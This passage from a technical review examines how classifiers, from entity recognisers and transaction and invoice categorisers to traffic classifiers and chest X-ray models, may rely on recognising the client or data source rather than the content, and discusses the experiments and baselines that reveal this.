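A baseline model that received only the label names, with none of the five measures, scored 42.3 on new datasets, 13.0 points below the full model. On familiar datasets, the baseline scored 73.3 and the full model 73.0. Annotator identifiers showed the reverse pattern, helping only with known annotators. Definitions add nothing on a familiar dataset because the model has already learned the dataset's conventions from the training examples. The gain on new datasets is strong evidence that the model uses the definitions and examples, because a metadata gain that appears only on new clients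 can't come from looking up known ones.

The model still kept some labelling habits from training. The training datasets had no label for political parties and marked them as organisations, and the model often continued to do so even when a new list defined "political party" as a separate type. Its F1 score for that type was 34.9, compared with 11.2 for the baseline. Varying the list can't do much about this problem, because the model learned to associate the organisation label with a kind of entity rather than with a particular list.

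### Putting the dataset's name in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach to conflicting definitions and told the model which dataset each text came from. For instance, the ACE dataset counts pronouns such as "she" as persons, but MultiNERD doesn't. A model can learn both conventions if the prompt includes the dataset's name. The researchers left the name out for datasets that weren't used in training.

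The dataset name is a pure client identifier. On known datasets it worked as intended, improving scores most on datasets that shared labels with others. Among the more common entity types, the largest gains were for "facility" (22.0 points) and "time" (12.4 points), both of which have conflicting definitions. In MultiNERD, "time" means a well-defined period such as Christmas, while in OntoNotes it can be any expression of time, such as "3 pm".

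In the ablation by Yang and colleagues, training with dataset names seems to have made the model slightly worse at generalising to new datasets. The model trained with names averaged 58.8 on held-out datasets, and the model with neither names nor relabelling averaged 60.5. Presumably the model trained with names learned to attach definitions to names that a new dataset doesn't have.

Using a name is an easy way to keep each known dataset's conventions apart, but what the model learns from it is of little use to new clients. Relabelling expresses the same differences in words that a new client can also use, such as "location (without country)". This takes more work, about 80 hours for the four annotators Yang and colleagues employed. For a company with a fixed set of clients, names may well be the better choice.

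### Classifiers that receive their labels with each request

These systems date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, researchers have added varied label lists to test data and applied similar methods to classifiers that label whole texts.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2024) made a dataset, described in *DynamicNER*, in which the list of entity types varies. They replaced types with synonyms, mixed broad and narrow types, left some out and merged others, which produced 725 different lists for the English part alone. Their own method, using a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 73.8 on the English texts with a fixed list and 68.2 with varied lists. The drop doesn't measure memorisation, because they trained the model separately for each version and the versions are different tasks. Training on the fixed list and testing on the varied ones would measure it better.

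*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small content-moderation model that receives its tasks and labels as part of the input. Its average F1 score for detecting harmful prompts was 87.7, close to the 89.4 of the best of several much larger models. These tests show that the model accurately identifies harmful text, which it was trained to do, but they don't show that it could follow a new client's list of labels.

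Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, directly test a classifier on new label lists. They designed it so that its output can't depend on label order, and in training they replaced the correct label with a randomly chosen synonym. However, the combination of labels can still identify a dataset.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same four news datasets, which raised its accuracy by an average of 54 points on new texts from those datasets and 32 points on four datasets with other label lists. Much of what the model learned therefore carried over, although the two groups of datasets may differ in difficulty. The fine-tuned Llama model was more accurate than their own classifier on all eight datasets, but each pass through the training data took well over a hundred times as long.

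### Which unfamiliar labels a model can learn to read

Clients often use labels that make sense only to their own staff. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, studied how training affects a model's ability to handle such wording. The model, Ru-Jev, was trained on thirteen Russian-language tasks. It scores each label against the text without access to the rest of the list, so it can't recognise a client by its combination of labels, though it can still depend on familiar wording.

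Beskorovainyi compared two releases. He trained the later one on many labels that each appeared in several forms, such as an English word, a Russian word and the English word spelled in Cyrillic. He then tested both releases on the same 1,000 questions, changing only the wording of the 18 possible labels. The table shows accuracy when the model chose among five labels (20% by chance) and among all 18 (5.6% by chance). For jargon, slang and codes, it includes only labels for which a check found no training label that was identical or began the same way.

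| Wording of the labels | Five labels: earlier | Five labels: later | Eighteen labels: earlier | Eighteen labels: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian words used in training both | 95.6% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 55.0% | 78.6% | 32.8% | 47.0% |
| Office slang | 59.5% | 76.1% | 36.9% | 41.9% |
| Department names | 83.5% | 86.9% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Abbreviations | 42.0% | 36.0% | not tested | not tested |
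| Opaque codes | 13.5% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

The later release did better on every kind of wording made of real words, but the reasons differ. The jargon labels are English words in Cyrillic spelling, and Beskorovainyi had added Cyrillic spellings of other English labels to the training data to improve the jargon score. Two runs that accidentally omitted those spellings scored about the same on jargon as the earlier release. In a later comparison of runs with the same random seed, the added spellings raised the jargon score by about 20 points with five labels and about 26 with eighteen. The model had learned to read one type of rewording, even in new labels, which is useful but much narrower than learning to read labels in general.

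Part of the other gains came from a shift in which labels the model preferred. The earlier release almost never chose the label for general questions when it was worded as slang, and the later one chose it often. Beskorovainyi corrected for such preferences by fitting one adjustment per label. Across all 18 slang labels, the correction cut the gain with five options from 13.2 to 6.6 points. It also removed the later release's apparent loss on abbreviations but left most of the jargon gain.

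The two releases also differ in their training schedules and data splits, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The later release was not consistently better on new tasks. Its accuracy was 8.4 points lower on news headlines and 5.6 points higher on emotions. After a similar correction, it was 3.4 points lower on headlines and 1.4 points higher on emotions.

The failure on opaque codes is unsurprising, because training on other wordings can't teach a model what a client's code means. If a client names a category with three unexplained letters, the model needs either an explanation in the prompt or past examples from that client. Without an explanation, the model can use the label correctly only by identifying the client and recalling what the code means for them, so such codes push it towards memorising clients.

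A language model can write some of the missing explanations. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) describes a system in which a large model receives the label names and a task description, then writes definitions and rules for telling similar labels apart. This could clarify a label like "billing dispute", but the large model has no more information about an opaque code than the classifier does, unless the task description explains it.

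*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) instead derives its rules from the classifier's errors. The system finds pairs of labels that the classifier often confuses, generates a rule for each pair and adds the relevant rules to the prompt. Such rules can capture a client's conventions without storing them in the model's weights. But the system needs labelled examples to find the errors, so a new client would have to supply some first.

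## Bookkeeping: assigning transactions to accounts for companies old and new

A business has to file every payment and receipt under an *account*, such as "rent" or "office supplies". Its full list of accounts is its *chart of accounts*, which companies often design themselves. *TopoLedgerBERT* (Noels, Viaene and De Bie, 2024) gives the example of one company that puts all its vehicle costs in "cars and trucks" and another that has separate accounts for fuel, maintenance and insurance. The same petrol receipt therefore belongs in different accounts at the two companies.

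Here the clients are companies, and the content is a line from a bank statement or the text of an invoice. A company's past transactions are useful because they show its conventions. But a model can rely on them too heavily, repeating the accounts the company used before regardless of what it bought this time.

### Remembering where each vendor's bills went

The simplest way to automate the task is to record which account a company used for each vendor and assign the next payment to that vendor to the same account. *Large-Scale Personalized Categorization of Financial Transactions* (Lesner, Ran and colleagues, 2020) reports that many makers of accounting software still did this. The research was done at Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program used by millions of small businesses. The rule does well on vendors that the company has paid before. But about half of all transactions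 involve a party that is new to the company, so the rule can't get much more than half of them right, and its accuracy starts near zero for a new company.

Intuit's own system, the subject of an earlier paper by Lesner, Ran and colleagues (2019), *Large Scale Personalized Categorization of Financial Transactions*, fills this gap with other companies' records. It can't rely on account names, because the same name may mean different things at different companies. Instead, it uses information about which vendors companies file together. Suppose a company has always filed its Comcast bills under "misc 2" and now pays Verizon for the first time. If many other companies keep Comcast and Verizon in one account, "misc 2" is a good guess, whatever the name means. The strength of the link between vendors $i$ and $j$ is

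$$s_{ij} = \tfrac12\big[P(i \in a \mid j \in a) + P(j \in a \mid i \in a)\big],$$

where $a$ is an account at a company that deals with both. If 1,000 such accounts contain Comcast, 800 contain Verizon and 400 contain both, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4 and the strength is 0.45. The system lowers the score for rare vendors, which may share an account by chance.

The system learns about Comcast and Verizon from other companies' records. It uses a company's own records only to determine which account that company assigns its Comcast bills to, so it can help a company that joined last month. The first version left 56% fewer transactions uncategorised than the software it replaced and made 28% fewer errors.

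### Company history as an input

*Categorization of Financial Transactions in QuickBooks* (2021) describes a later Intuit system with separate solutions for customers at different stages, from new to established. It combined one shared model with a small extra model for each company, so Intuit had to maintain more than a million models. Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2025), in *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks*, propose replacing it with a single system. The new system first searches the company's past transactions for similar descriptions and suggests the accounts used for them. If this yields too few suggestions, a graph neural network supplies the rest. This network represents each transaction partly through the records linked to it, here the company and its earlier transactions.

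The training data were 3 million transactions from 15,000 companies. The test set contained the two latest transactions from each of 7,500 active companies. The table shows how often the first suggestion was right.

| System | All transactions | Account the company had used before | Account new to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction text only | 43.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Most similar past transactions | 65.8% | 79.7% | 0.2% |
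| Graph model | 63.4% | 72.3% | 22.1% |
| Both combined | 68.7% | 78.6% | 20.8% |

Company history clearly helps a lot, although the 25-point difference between the first and last rows isn't due to metadata alone, because the models differ in other ways too. The scores imply that about one in six test transactions belonged in an account the company hadn't used before. Copying from the company's past can't work for these, which explains the 0.2% score. The graph model can suggest accounts it learned from other companies, and it was right about a fifth of the time.

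In one variant of the graph model, Dong and colleagues removed the direct links between a transaction and the company's earlier ones, so that information about the company's past reached the model only indirectly. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 51.4% on accounts the company had used before but rose from 22.1% to 26.9% on new ones. Direct access to history apparently makes the model repeat old choices somewhat too often, but the resulting loss of accuracy on new accounts is much smaller than the gain on previously used ones.

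The researchers also had to block a cruder shortcut. In the training data, every past transaction is linked to its account, which is the answer the model should predict. A model that learns to follow this link will fail on a new transaction, which has no link yet. So they hid the links of the transactions used as training examples at each stage. Without this, the graph model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 24.2%.

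Dong and colleagues present the system as a way to help new customers, but they tested it on active ones and don't break down the results by length of history. The text-only model's 43.8% is probably the best guide to the system's accuracy for a company with no past transactions. The 22.1% instead measures how well the model does when an established company starts using another account.

### One model for 44 companies

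QuickBooks supplies a company's history to the model with each request. A model can also store this history in its weights during training, and then it matters much more whether the company was in the training data. *Machine learning for financial transaction classification across companies* (Jørgensen and Igel, 2021) studied models of this type using data from the accounting firm PwC in Denmark.

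They first trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each of 473 companies. Each forest learned from the first 70% of its company's transactions and predicted the accounts of the rest. Overall accuracy was 80.5%, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed test transactions whose accounts hadn't appeared in training.

A single model for several companies needs a common set of labels. *Multilingual Natural Language Processing for Applications in the Financial Domain* (Jørgensen, 2023) describes how accountants manually mapped the accounts of 44 companies to a standard chart. They reduced 3,549 accounts to 54 and left out another 1,545, some because they were too specific to one company. This process removed many of the differences in convention that make the task hard. Jørgensen and Igel then trained one forest on all the companies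 and tested it in several ways.

| Test | All 44 companies | Six pharmacies only |
|---|---|---|
| Later transactions of known companies | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| One company left out of training | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| One whole sector left out | 51.9% | |

Getting almost two thirds of a new company's transactions right is useful when the alternative is to file them all by hand. The fall from 80.8% doesn't measure how much the model relied on recognising companies, because a new company also has new suppliers and a different mix of purchases. The researchers could have measured this reliance by repeating the test on left-out companies without the features that describe the client.

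Some of those features could easily identify a company. One was a description of the client's sector. The 44 companies belonged to 28 sectors. Six were pharmacies, so the other 38 were spread over 27 sectors, and at least 16 of them must have been the only company in their sector. For these companies, the sector description works as an identifier, much like an annotator's unique demographic profile. Another feature was the distance between the client and the other party. A precise distance can identify a particular client and supplier, which is useless for a new client.

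The last row of the table also exaggerates how much a model loses when it has seen no similar company. When a company is the only one in its sector, leaving out the company is the same test as leaving out the sector. But the researchers averaged the company results over 44 companies and the sector results over 28 sectors, so these lone companies count for more in the sector average. Since the model did worse on them, the sector average would have been lower even if no individual result had changed.

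### Seven clients of one accountancy firm

The most informative study on client identity is much smaller. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) used invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm, including the line items, which describe what each client bought. Professional accountants had categorised the invoices. The researchers kept the 12 categories with more than 40 invoices each, which left 2,168 of the 2,423 invoices.

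The firm uses its own set of categories, so the model doesn't have to learn a separate chart of accounts for each client. But identical invoices can belong in different categories. If a restaurant buys vegetables to cook, the invoice goes under "purchases". If a company pays for its director's private groceries, the invoice goes in the *directors' loan account*, which records what the director and the company owe each other. The right category depends on who paid and whether the purchase was for the business, and the invoice may not show either.

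Ceccherini and colleagues compared their language models with a simple vendor rule. The rule assigns each invoice to the category most common for that vendor in training, and assigns every invoice from an unfamiliar vendor to "purchases", the largest category. On a random split, it had an average F1 score of about 0.88 over the 12 categories. The rule ignores what the client bought, so it serves as an identifier-only baseline that uses the vendor's identity instead of the client's.

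The best language model was SBERT, which has 22 million parameters and turns text into a vector of 384 numbers. With its original weights and a simple classifier on top, it did worse than the vendor rule. The researchers then fine-tuned its last two, four or six layers, with and without a short description of the client's business, such as "Fish and Chip restaurant", before the invoice text. The table gives F1 scores on the random split.

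| Method | Average | Purchases | Directors' loan account | Petrol and oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor rule | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| SBERT, invoice only (six layers) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SBERT, invoice and description (two layers) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The version with the description had an accuracy of 0.96. The vendor rule is nearly as good as SBERT in several categories but does worse where invoices from one vendor can belong to more than one category. For example, a supermarket may sell a client both food and fuel, and only the line items show which the client bought.

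Vendor names probably matter a great deal to SBERT too. Before fine-tuning, its vectors grouped invoices by vendor more clearly than by category. When fine-tuned on only the vendor's name, the date and the price, SBERT still reached a best accuracy of 0.92 (on a single split). So a model can do well on known clients while making little use of the line items.

### The test on a client left out of training

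Ceccherini and colleagues next trained on six clients and tested on the seventh, leaving out each client in turn. The vendor rule did far worse than either SBERT or DeBERTa, a larger language model, largely because it has no entry for vendors that only the new client uses. It labels all invoices from those vendors "purchases", so it gets them right only when they happen to be purchases.

SBERT's average F1 score with no data from the new client was below 0.9 and about 10% higher than DeBERTa's. (The researchers give the exact scores only in a graph.) They conclude that the line items carry meaning that transfers to unfamiliar vendors. That is plausible, but an unfamiliar vendor's name can also carry meaning. A language model can guess that an invoice from "Northside Tyres" is for vehicle repairs even if it has never seen the name. The left-out test used only the best configurations, which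 included the line items. Repeating it with only the vendor's name, the date and the price would show how much the line items contribute for new clients.

The researchers then measured how quickly the models adapt to a new client. They moved up to 80% of the client's invoices from the test set into the training and validation data, and fine-tuned the models again from scratch. Repeating this with larger shares gives an *onboarding curve*, which shows how the score on the client's remaining invoices changes as the model learns from more of them. SBERT needed about 100 of the client's invoices on average to reach an F1 score of 0.9, and DeBERTa needed 174. Both kept improving towards their scores on the random split.

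SBERT needed about a hundred invoices from a client, nearly a third of the 310 or so that an average client has in this dataset. A small business may take a few months to accumulate that many. This number is more useful to an accountancy firm than a single score on new clients. If the accountants categorise the first hundred invoices by hand, the model can categorise most of the rest.

The curve doesn't reveal what the model learns from those hundred invoices, though. It could be learning which account goes with each of the client's vendors, which habits are peculiar to the client, or how to read kinds of invoice that the other six clients never received. Simply memorising vendors would already produce a rising curve. If vendor $v$ sends a share $s_v$ of the client's invoices, the probability that the next invoice comes from a vendor already seen among $n$ randomly chosen ones is

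$$1 - \sum_v s_v (1 - s_v)^n.$$

Suppose 20 regular vendors each send 4% of the invoices and the remaining 20% come from vendors that the client uses only once. The chance that the model has already seen the next invoice's vendor is 51% after 25 invoices, 70% after 50 and 79% after 100, and it never exceeds 80%. A model that only memorised vendors would therefore make most of its improvement in the first hundred invoices and then level off. Scoring invoices from familiar and unfamiliar vendors separately at each point on the curve would show how much of the improvement comes from memorising vendors.

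A real firm receives a new client's invoices in order, and the first hundred may contain no annual insurance bill and nothing from suppliers the client starts using in summer. Ceccherini and colleagues don't say that they added the oldest invoices first. If they chose at random, their hundred invoices cover the whole period better than a new client's first hundred would, and a real firm probably needs more.

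The test set also changes from point to point on the curve. When 80% of an average client's invoices are used for training, only about 60 remain for testing, spread over as many as 12 categories. A single mistake in a rare category can noticeably change the average F1 score. A fixed test set of each client's latest invoices would make the points on the curve easier to compare.

### Does the business description identify the client?

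The description of the client's business is the only client metadata in this study. On the random split, adding it raised SBERT's accuracy by 1.6 points with two layers fine-tuned and by 1.1 points with four or six. Each test set had 434 invoices, so 1.1 points is about five invoices.

Nearly all of the improvement in the average F1 score comes from two categories that are easy to confuse. Between the best versions with and without the description, the score for directors' loans rises from 0.53 to 0.71 and the score for purchases from 0.95 to 0.98. No other category changes by more than 0.02. (The two versions differ in the number of fine-tuned layers, so the description may not account for all of the difference.)

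It makes sense that the description helps with exactly these categories. Groceries are an ordinary purchase for a restaurant, but for a haulage company they are more likely to be the director's own shopping. A model that has learned to assess whether a purchase suits the business could do the same for a florist or a dentist absent from its training data.

But the dataset has only seven clients, in various lines of business. If no two share a description, "Logistics and Transport" identifies one company as well as a code would. If that company's director often buys groceries on the company's account and the other directors never do, the model could learn that groceries at this client are usually a director's loan, which is identity lookup. On the random split, both kinds of model would make the same predictions. Either would work for the accountancy firm's existing clients, as long as the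 directors keep their habits.

The left-out-client test could have helped to separate these explanations, but as reported it does not. SBERT's best configuration included the description, and Ceccherini and colleagues don't report a left-out-client run without it, so the test doesn't show whether metadata helps with new clients. The score is also averaged over the categories, whereas the question is mainly about directors' loans.

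Even the complete comparison would be conclusive only if the description improved predictions for clients left out of training, because the model must then have learned something from its meaning. If predictions didn't improve, the model might be relying on lookup, or six descriptions might be too few to learn from. A model that has seen one restaurant and one haulage company has little basis for inferring how the type of business affects the treatment of groceries in general.

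Replacing each description with an arbitrary code and retraining, as in the control proposed for Zendesk's label lists, would show whether identifying the company is enough on its own to raise the score for directors' loans to about 0.71. This experiment would be quick, since fine-tuning SBERT took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. A better experiment, though more work, would add several clients in the same trade, train on some and test on the others. The description would then no longer single out one company, so the experiment would be a fairer test of whether its meaning helps.

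### What seven clients can support

Ceccherini and colleagues reasonably describe their sample as modest and their results as evidence that a small in-house model is viable in this setting. The large gap between the vendor rule and the language models on new clients is easy to believe, since the rule cannot handle unfamiliar vendors. The figure of 100 invoices is much less certain because it is an average over seven clients that may differ greatly, and another seven could easily give 50 or 200. The number of clients matters even more for small effects, such as the effect of the description, because even a gain for all seven clients would have a two-sided p-value of 1/64.

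The left-out models also learned from only six companies. A firm with hundreds of clients could train on many more kinds of business and vendor, and its model might need fewer invoices from each new client.

Aluffi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation*, used still fewer companies. They trained and validated a model on the bank transactions of two British manufacturers and kept a third for testing. Experts also checked 100 predictions for each of six more manufacturers. Accuracy on held-out data was 73.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. To correct for artificial examples added in training, the researchers adjusted the model's outputs to match how often each category occurs in real data, but those data came from the same two companies. The adjustment could therefore bias predictions for every later client towards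 the categories common at those two, even though the model receives no client metadata. This may do little harm for other manufacturers, but it could be a problem for a restaurant.

The seven clients in the invoice study also share an accountancy firm. One of the 12 categories is the accountancy fee, and those invoices look much alike because they all come from that firm. The vendor rule's F1 score for them is 1.00 on the random split, and they should stay easy to classify when a client is left out, because the other six have invoices from the same firm. More importantly, the firm's staff decided how to treat the doubtful cases, so a model tested on a left-out client has still been trained on the firm's conventions. A business with a different accountant would be a harder test.

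Other researchers can't easily settle these questions, because the invoices are confidential and the original researchers will release only part of their code. But the accountancy firm can record which categories the model suggests for each new client, with and without the description, before anyone corrects them. Each new client would then add one independent observation.

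## When the source can be recognised without an identifier: network traffic, X-rays and prompt datasets

Deleting the client identifier doesn't prevent identity lookup if the rest of the input reveals the client, as product names may in Zendesk's tickets. The metadata gain doesn't measure this kind of lookup, so researchers studying network traffic, chest X-rays and harmful prompts have had to measure it in other ways.

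### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators often want to know what kind of service a connection carries, such as a video call or a game. Encryption hides the content, but an operator can still see the size, direction and timing of each data packet. A traffic classifier uses these measurements to predict the application or the type of service. It usually classifies one *flow* at a time. A flow is the set of packets that a device and a server exchange over a short period.

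Published classifiers often score between 95% and 99%. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) tested how much such scores depend on how the data is split. They gave their models only the packet measurements and used the addresses, server names and recording numbers only to divide the data.

The first corpus contains 164,348 flows from 75 recordings made on a commercial 5G network. Each recording holds the traffic of one of 15 applications, and the model predicts which of six service types the application belongs to. Each recording counts as a client, so knowing the client is enough to know the label. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the service types.

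| Method | Random split | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording number only | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Neural network | 0.992 | 0.567 |
| AppScanner, a method from 2016 | 0.996 | 0.640 |

The first row is an identifier-only baseline, a small decision tree trained on one column. A tree trained on the server's address alone scored even higher on the random split, at 0.999. The recording baseline scored zero on held-out recordings, which only confirms that the researchers made the split correctly.

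These baselines show that a model could score above 0.98 by recognising the recording, but the neural network never received the recording number. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked whether the network could have inferred which recording a flow came from. They trained a simple classifier to name the recording from the network's internal representation of a flow, and it was 29 percentage points more accurate than always naming the most common recording. Using the raw packet measurements instead gave a similar advantage of 28 points, so the measurements themselves carry information about the recording. The researchers also tried to train this information out of the network, without success.

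But recognition may not explain the whole fall from 0.992 to 0.567. Some applications have only one or two recordings, so holding out recordings can remove an application from training. In one split, the test set contained all the traffic from the game Roblox, and the only training examples of its service type came from another application, Zepeto. A model could fail on Roblox because its traffic is unlike Zepeto's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found that a set of decision trees using thirteen summary statistics per flow scored 0.849 on the held-out recordings, so the data contain much more transferable information than the neural network used.

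### Finding the source that leaks

The second corpus is a sample of 201,600 flows from a month of traffic on a national research network, divided equally among 18 categories. In networking, the client is the machine that opens a connection, which here is a user's device. Holding out whole devices to prevent lookup made no difference.

| What the test set contains | F1 of the neural network |
|---|---|
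| Randomly chosen flows | 0.7805 |
| Days absent from training | 0.7798 |
| The latest flows | 0.7811 |
| User addresses absent from training | 0.7791 |
| Servers absent from training | 0.5881 |

A third of the 48,072 user addresses appear on more than one day, so splitting by day hadn't already separated the users. Each score is an average over eight runs, which typically differ by about 0.006, so a true loss of more than about 0.01 on new users is unlikely.

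If the researchers had held out only users, this null result might have led them to conclude that their classifier worked equally well on anything new, although it loses 19 points on new servers. Splitting by recording day, the closest equivalent to the test that exposed the problem in the first corpus, would have been just as misleading. Researchers have to find out which source leaks in each dataset, and a column heading containing the word "client" is poor evidence that the client is that source.

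The difference is probably because one person uses many kinds of service, while a server usually provides only one. A model given only the server's address scored 0.772 on the random split and 0.026 on new servers. A model without the address might still recognise a server from its packets. For example, a server sends a certificate near the start of many connections, and the certificate's length varies from site to site.

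The sampling may also have hidden an effect of recognising users. If the 48,072 addresses are those in the sample, each user supplied only about four flows on average, too few to learn a user's habits. Sharma and colleagues don't include a baseline that uses only the user's address, which would have shown whether recognising users could help.

Whether reliance on servers is a fault depends on how an operator will use the classifier. Accuracy didn't fall on the latest flows, presumably because people kept using the same popular servers. The score of 0.588 is more relevant to traffic from new servers, although some of those may also run unfamiliar applications, which would be harder to classify even if the classifier didn't rely on recognising servers.

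Sharma and colleagues propose training a single-column baseline on every recorded identifier, under every possible split, before training the real model, and then using the split that reduces all these baselines to chance. This takes seconds and is a good way to find identifiers that may act as shortcuts, but the rule is hard to satisfy, even on their own data. On the first corpus, baselines using the server's address or its first part still scored 0.765 when they held out recordings. On the second, the server's name scored 0.791 even on new servers, because the dataset's creators had used that name to assign the labels. The method also can't test for a source that nobody recorded, such as the model of phone.

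### Scoring one feature at a time

*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) turns the single-column baseline into a score. Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency. There is no public dataset of cloud cryptojacking, so the study uses two older datasets of network attacks. One, DS2OS, contains 357,952 records of traffic between smart devices, of which 2.8% are attacks.

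For a feature $f$, they build a lookup table that assigns each value the label most common for it. The *leakage score* is the accuracy of this table:

$$L(f) = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{N} \max_{c} \hat p(y = c \mid f = v).$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $n_v$ is the number with value $v$, and $c$ runs over the labels. When one label is very common, every feature gets a high score, so they also calculate an adjusted version, where $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of the most common label:

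$$L^*(f) = \frac{L(f) - p_{\text{maj}}}{1 - p_{\text{maj}}}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 100 records, 90 normal and 10 attacks, from three devices. Device A has 50 normal records, device B has 40 normal records and 2 attacks, and device C has 8 attacks. The table labels A and B "normal" and C "attack", so it gets 98 records right and $L = 0.98$. Always answering "normal" would get 90 right, so $L^* = (0.98 - 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8$, which means that using the device alone removes 80% of the errors made by always answering "normal".

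In DS2OS, every feature has a raw score of at least 0.972, but the adjusted scores range from 0 for the device's location to 0.998 for the time of the record, with the source address at 0.403. Chakravorty and Elsayed explain that the attacks occurred in blocks of time. A classifier with all twelve features detected attacks with an F1 score of 0.999. The score fell to 0.90 without the time and to just over 0.8 without the other identifiers and addresses.

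The researchers build and test the lookup table on the same records, so a column of unique random numbers would get a perfect score. Times are often nearly unique, so a score of 0.998 on its own is weak evidence of a leak. The drop in F1 after removing the column is much better evidence, because the researchers measured it on separate test records. Testing the lookup table on separate records too, with times grouped into intervals, would avoid the problem.

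A score for single features also misses combinations, such as the demographic profiles that singled out individual annotators.

### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Its clients, three American hospital systems, supplied 158,323 X-rays. According to the labels, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

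A neural network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.98% of the test images from Mount Sinai and 99.95% of those from the NIH. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were an especially strong clue, but removing them wouldn't have prevented the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

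The researchers then trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. They compared it with a baseline that ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and so does no better than chance within a single hospital.

| Test images (AUC) | Hospital only | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.861 | 0.931 |
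| Mount Sinai | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.5 | 0.815 |

The baseline scores high because AUC is calculated over pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and most pairs contain images from different hospitals. In about 74% of pairs in the combined test set, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the hospital alone is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25%, both images are from the same hospital, and the baseline is right half the time. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86.

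The network scores far higher on the combined set than within either hospital, but this isn't conclusive evidence of lookup. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the combined set, and it can't have learned that the two hospitals have different rates. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients, most of them too ill to go to the radiology department, looked sicker. Adding the NIH images to training raised the combined score to 0.931 but hardly changed the scores within Mount Sinai (0.802 to 0.805) and the NIH (0.717 to 0.733). Most of the improvement must therefore have come from ranking patients from different hospitals against each other, which lookup would improve.

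The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is also easy to misread. The network didn't do worse on Indiana's patients than on those within either training hospital. It lost the advantage of comparing patients from hospitals with very different rates. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by changing each hospital's pneumonia rate. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% in every group.

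| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, performance improved at the training hospitals and worsened in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that the networks learned less about pneumonia itself when the hospital was a better clue. This is stronger evidence of a harmful shortcut than the original comparison.

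Training a model for one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network identified without error whether each of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the emergency department or the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department, so a classifier could use the department as a shortcut in the same way as a client's identity.

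Testing a classifier at a new hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, do well at every hospital, and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Patient attributes and newer X-ray studies

X-rays contain information about the patient as well as the hospital. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise patient attributes in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for having a pacemaker, but only 0.72 for being at least 63 years old. On two much larger public collections, the networks recognised sex almost perfectly, and age with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95.

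The researchers then made each attribute match the diagnosis exactly in the training data. For sex, all patients with heart failure were of one sex and all patients without it were of the other. On test data where sex and heart failure were unrelated, the network trained this way had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained without the match. For pneumonia, the same manipulation lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 on one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 on the other.

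An exact match between the disease and the attribute is an extreme case, because nothing in the training data indicates which one the network should learn. The experiment shows that networks often learn the attribute when either would work. It does not show how much they rely on the attribute when the match is partial, as it usually is in practice.

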